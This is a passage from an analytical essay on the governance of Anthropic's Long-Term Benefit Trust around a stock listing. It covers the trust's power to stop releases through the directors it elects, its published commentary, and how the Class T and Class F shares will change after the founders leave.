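Accounts of the trust's power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust stops decisions only through the directors it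 elects.

To stop a release that way, the trustees first have to learn of the danger. Then most of them have to agree that it is serious, their directors have to vote accordingly, and management has to comply. If each of these four steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the trust would succeed only 41% of the time. OpenAI's committee needs fewer steps because it can order a halt itself. If Anthropic let the trust delay a release for a month, the trustees could act without first getting the directors' agreement, and they would have a less drastic option than replacing directors.

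The trust can also put public pressure on the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own progress, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, and Anthropic plans to publish a report every year. If trustees used the commentary to state their disagreements with management, outsiders could judge whether the trust was doing anything. The trustees might also earn a reputation for speaking up, as dissenting directors in China seem to have done.

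The listing will probably make such disagreements more common. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects it to put the governance structure under increasing pressure. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita discuss the same tension in a podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for computing power.

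The trust will be strongest once most of the founders have left. The Class F share will then disappear, while the Class T share has no expiry date, so the trustees would choose four directors and scattered public shareholders would choose the other three. But according to Morley and colleagues, the founders believe that AI may soon become immensely powerful. If they are right, the trustees will face their hardest decisions while the founders are still in control.
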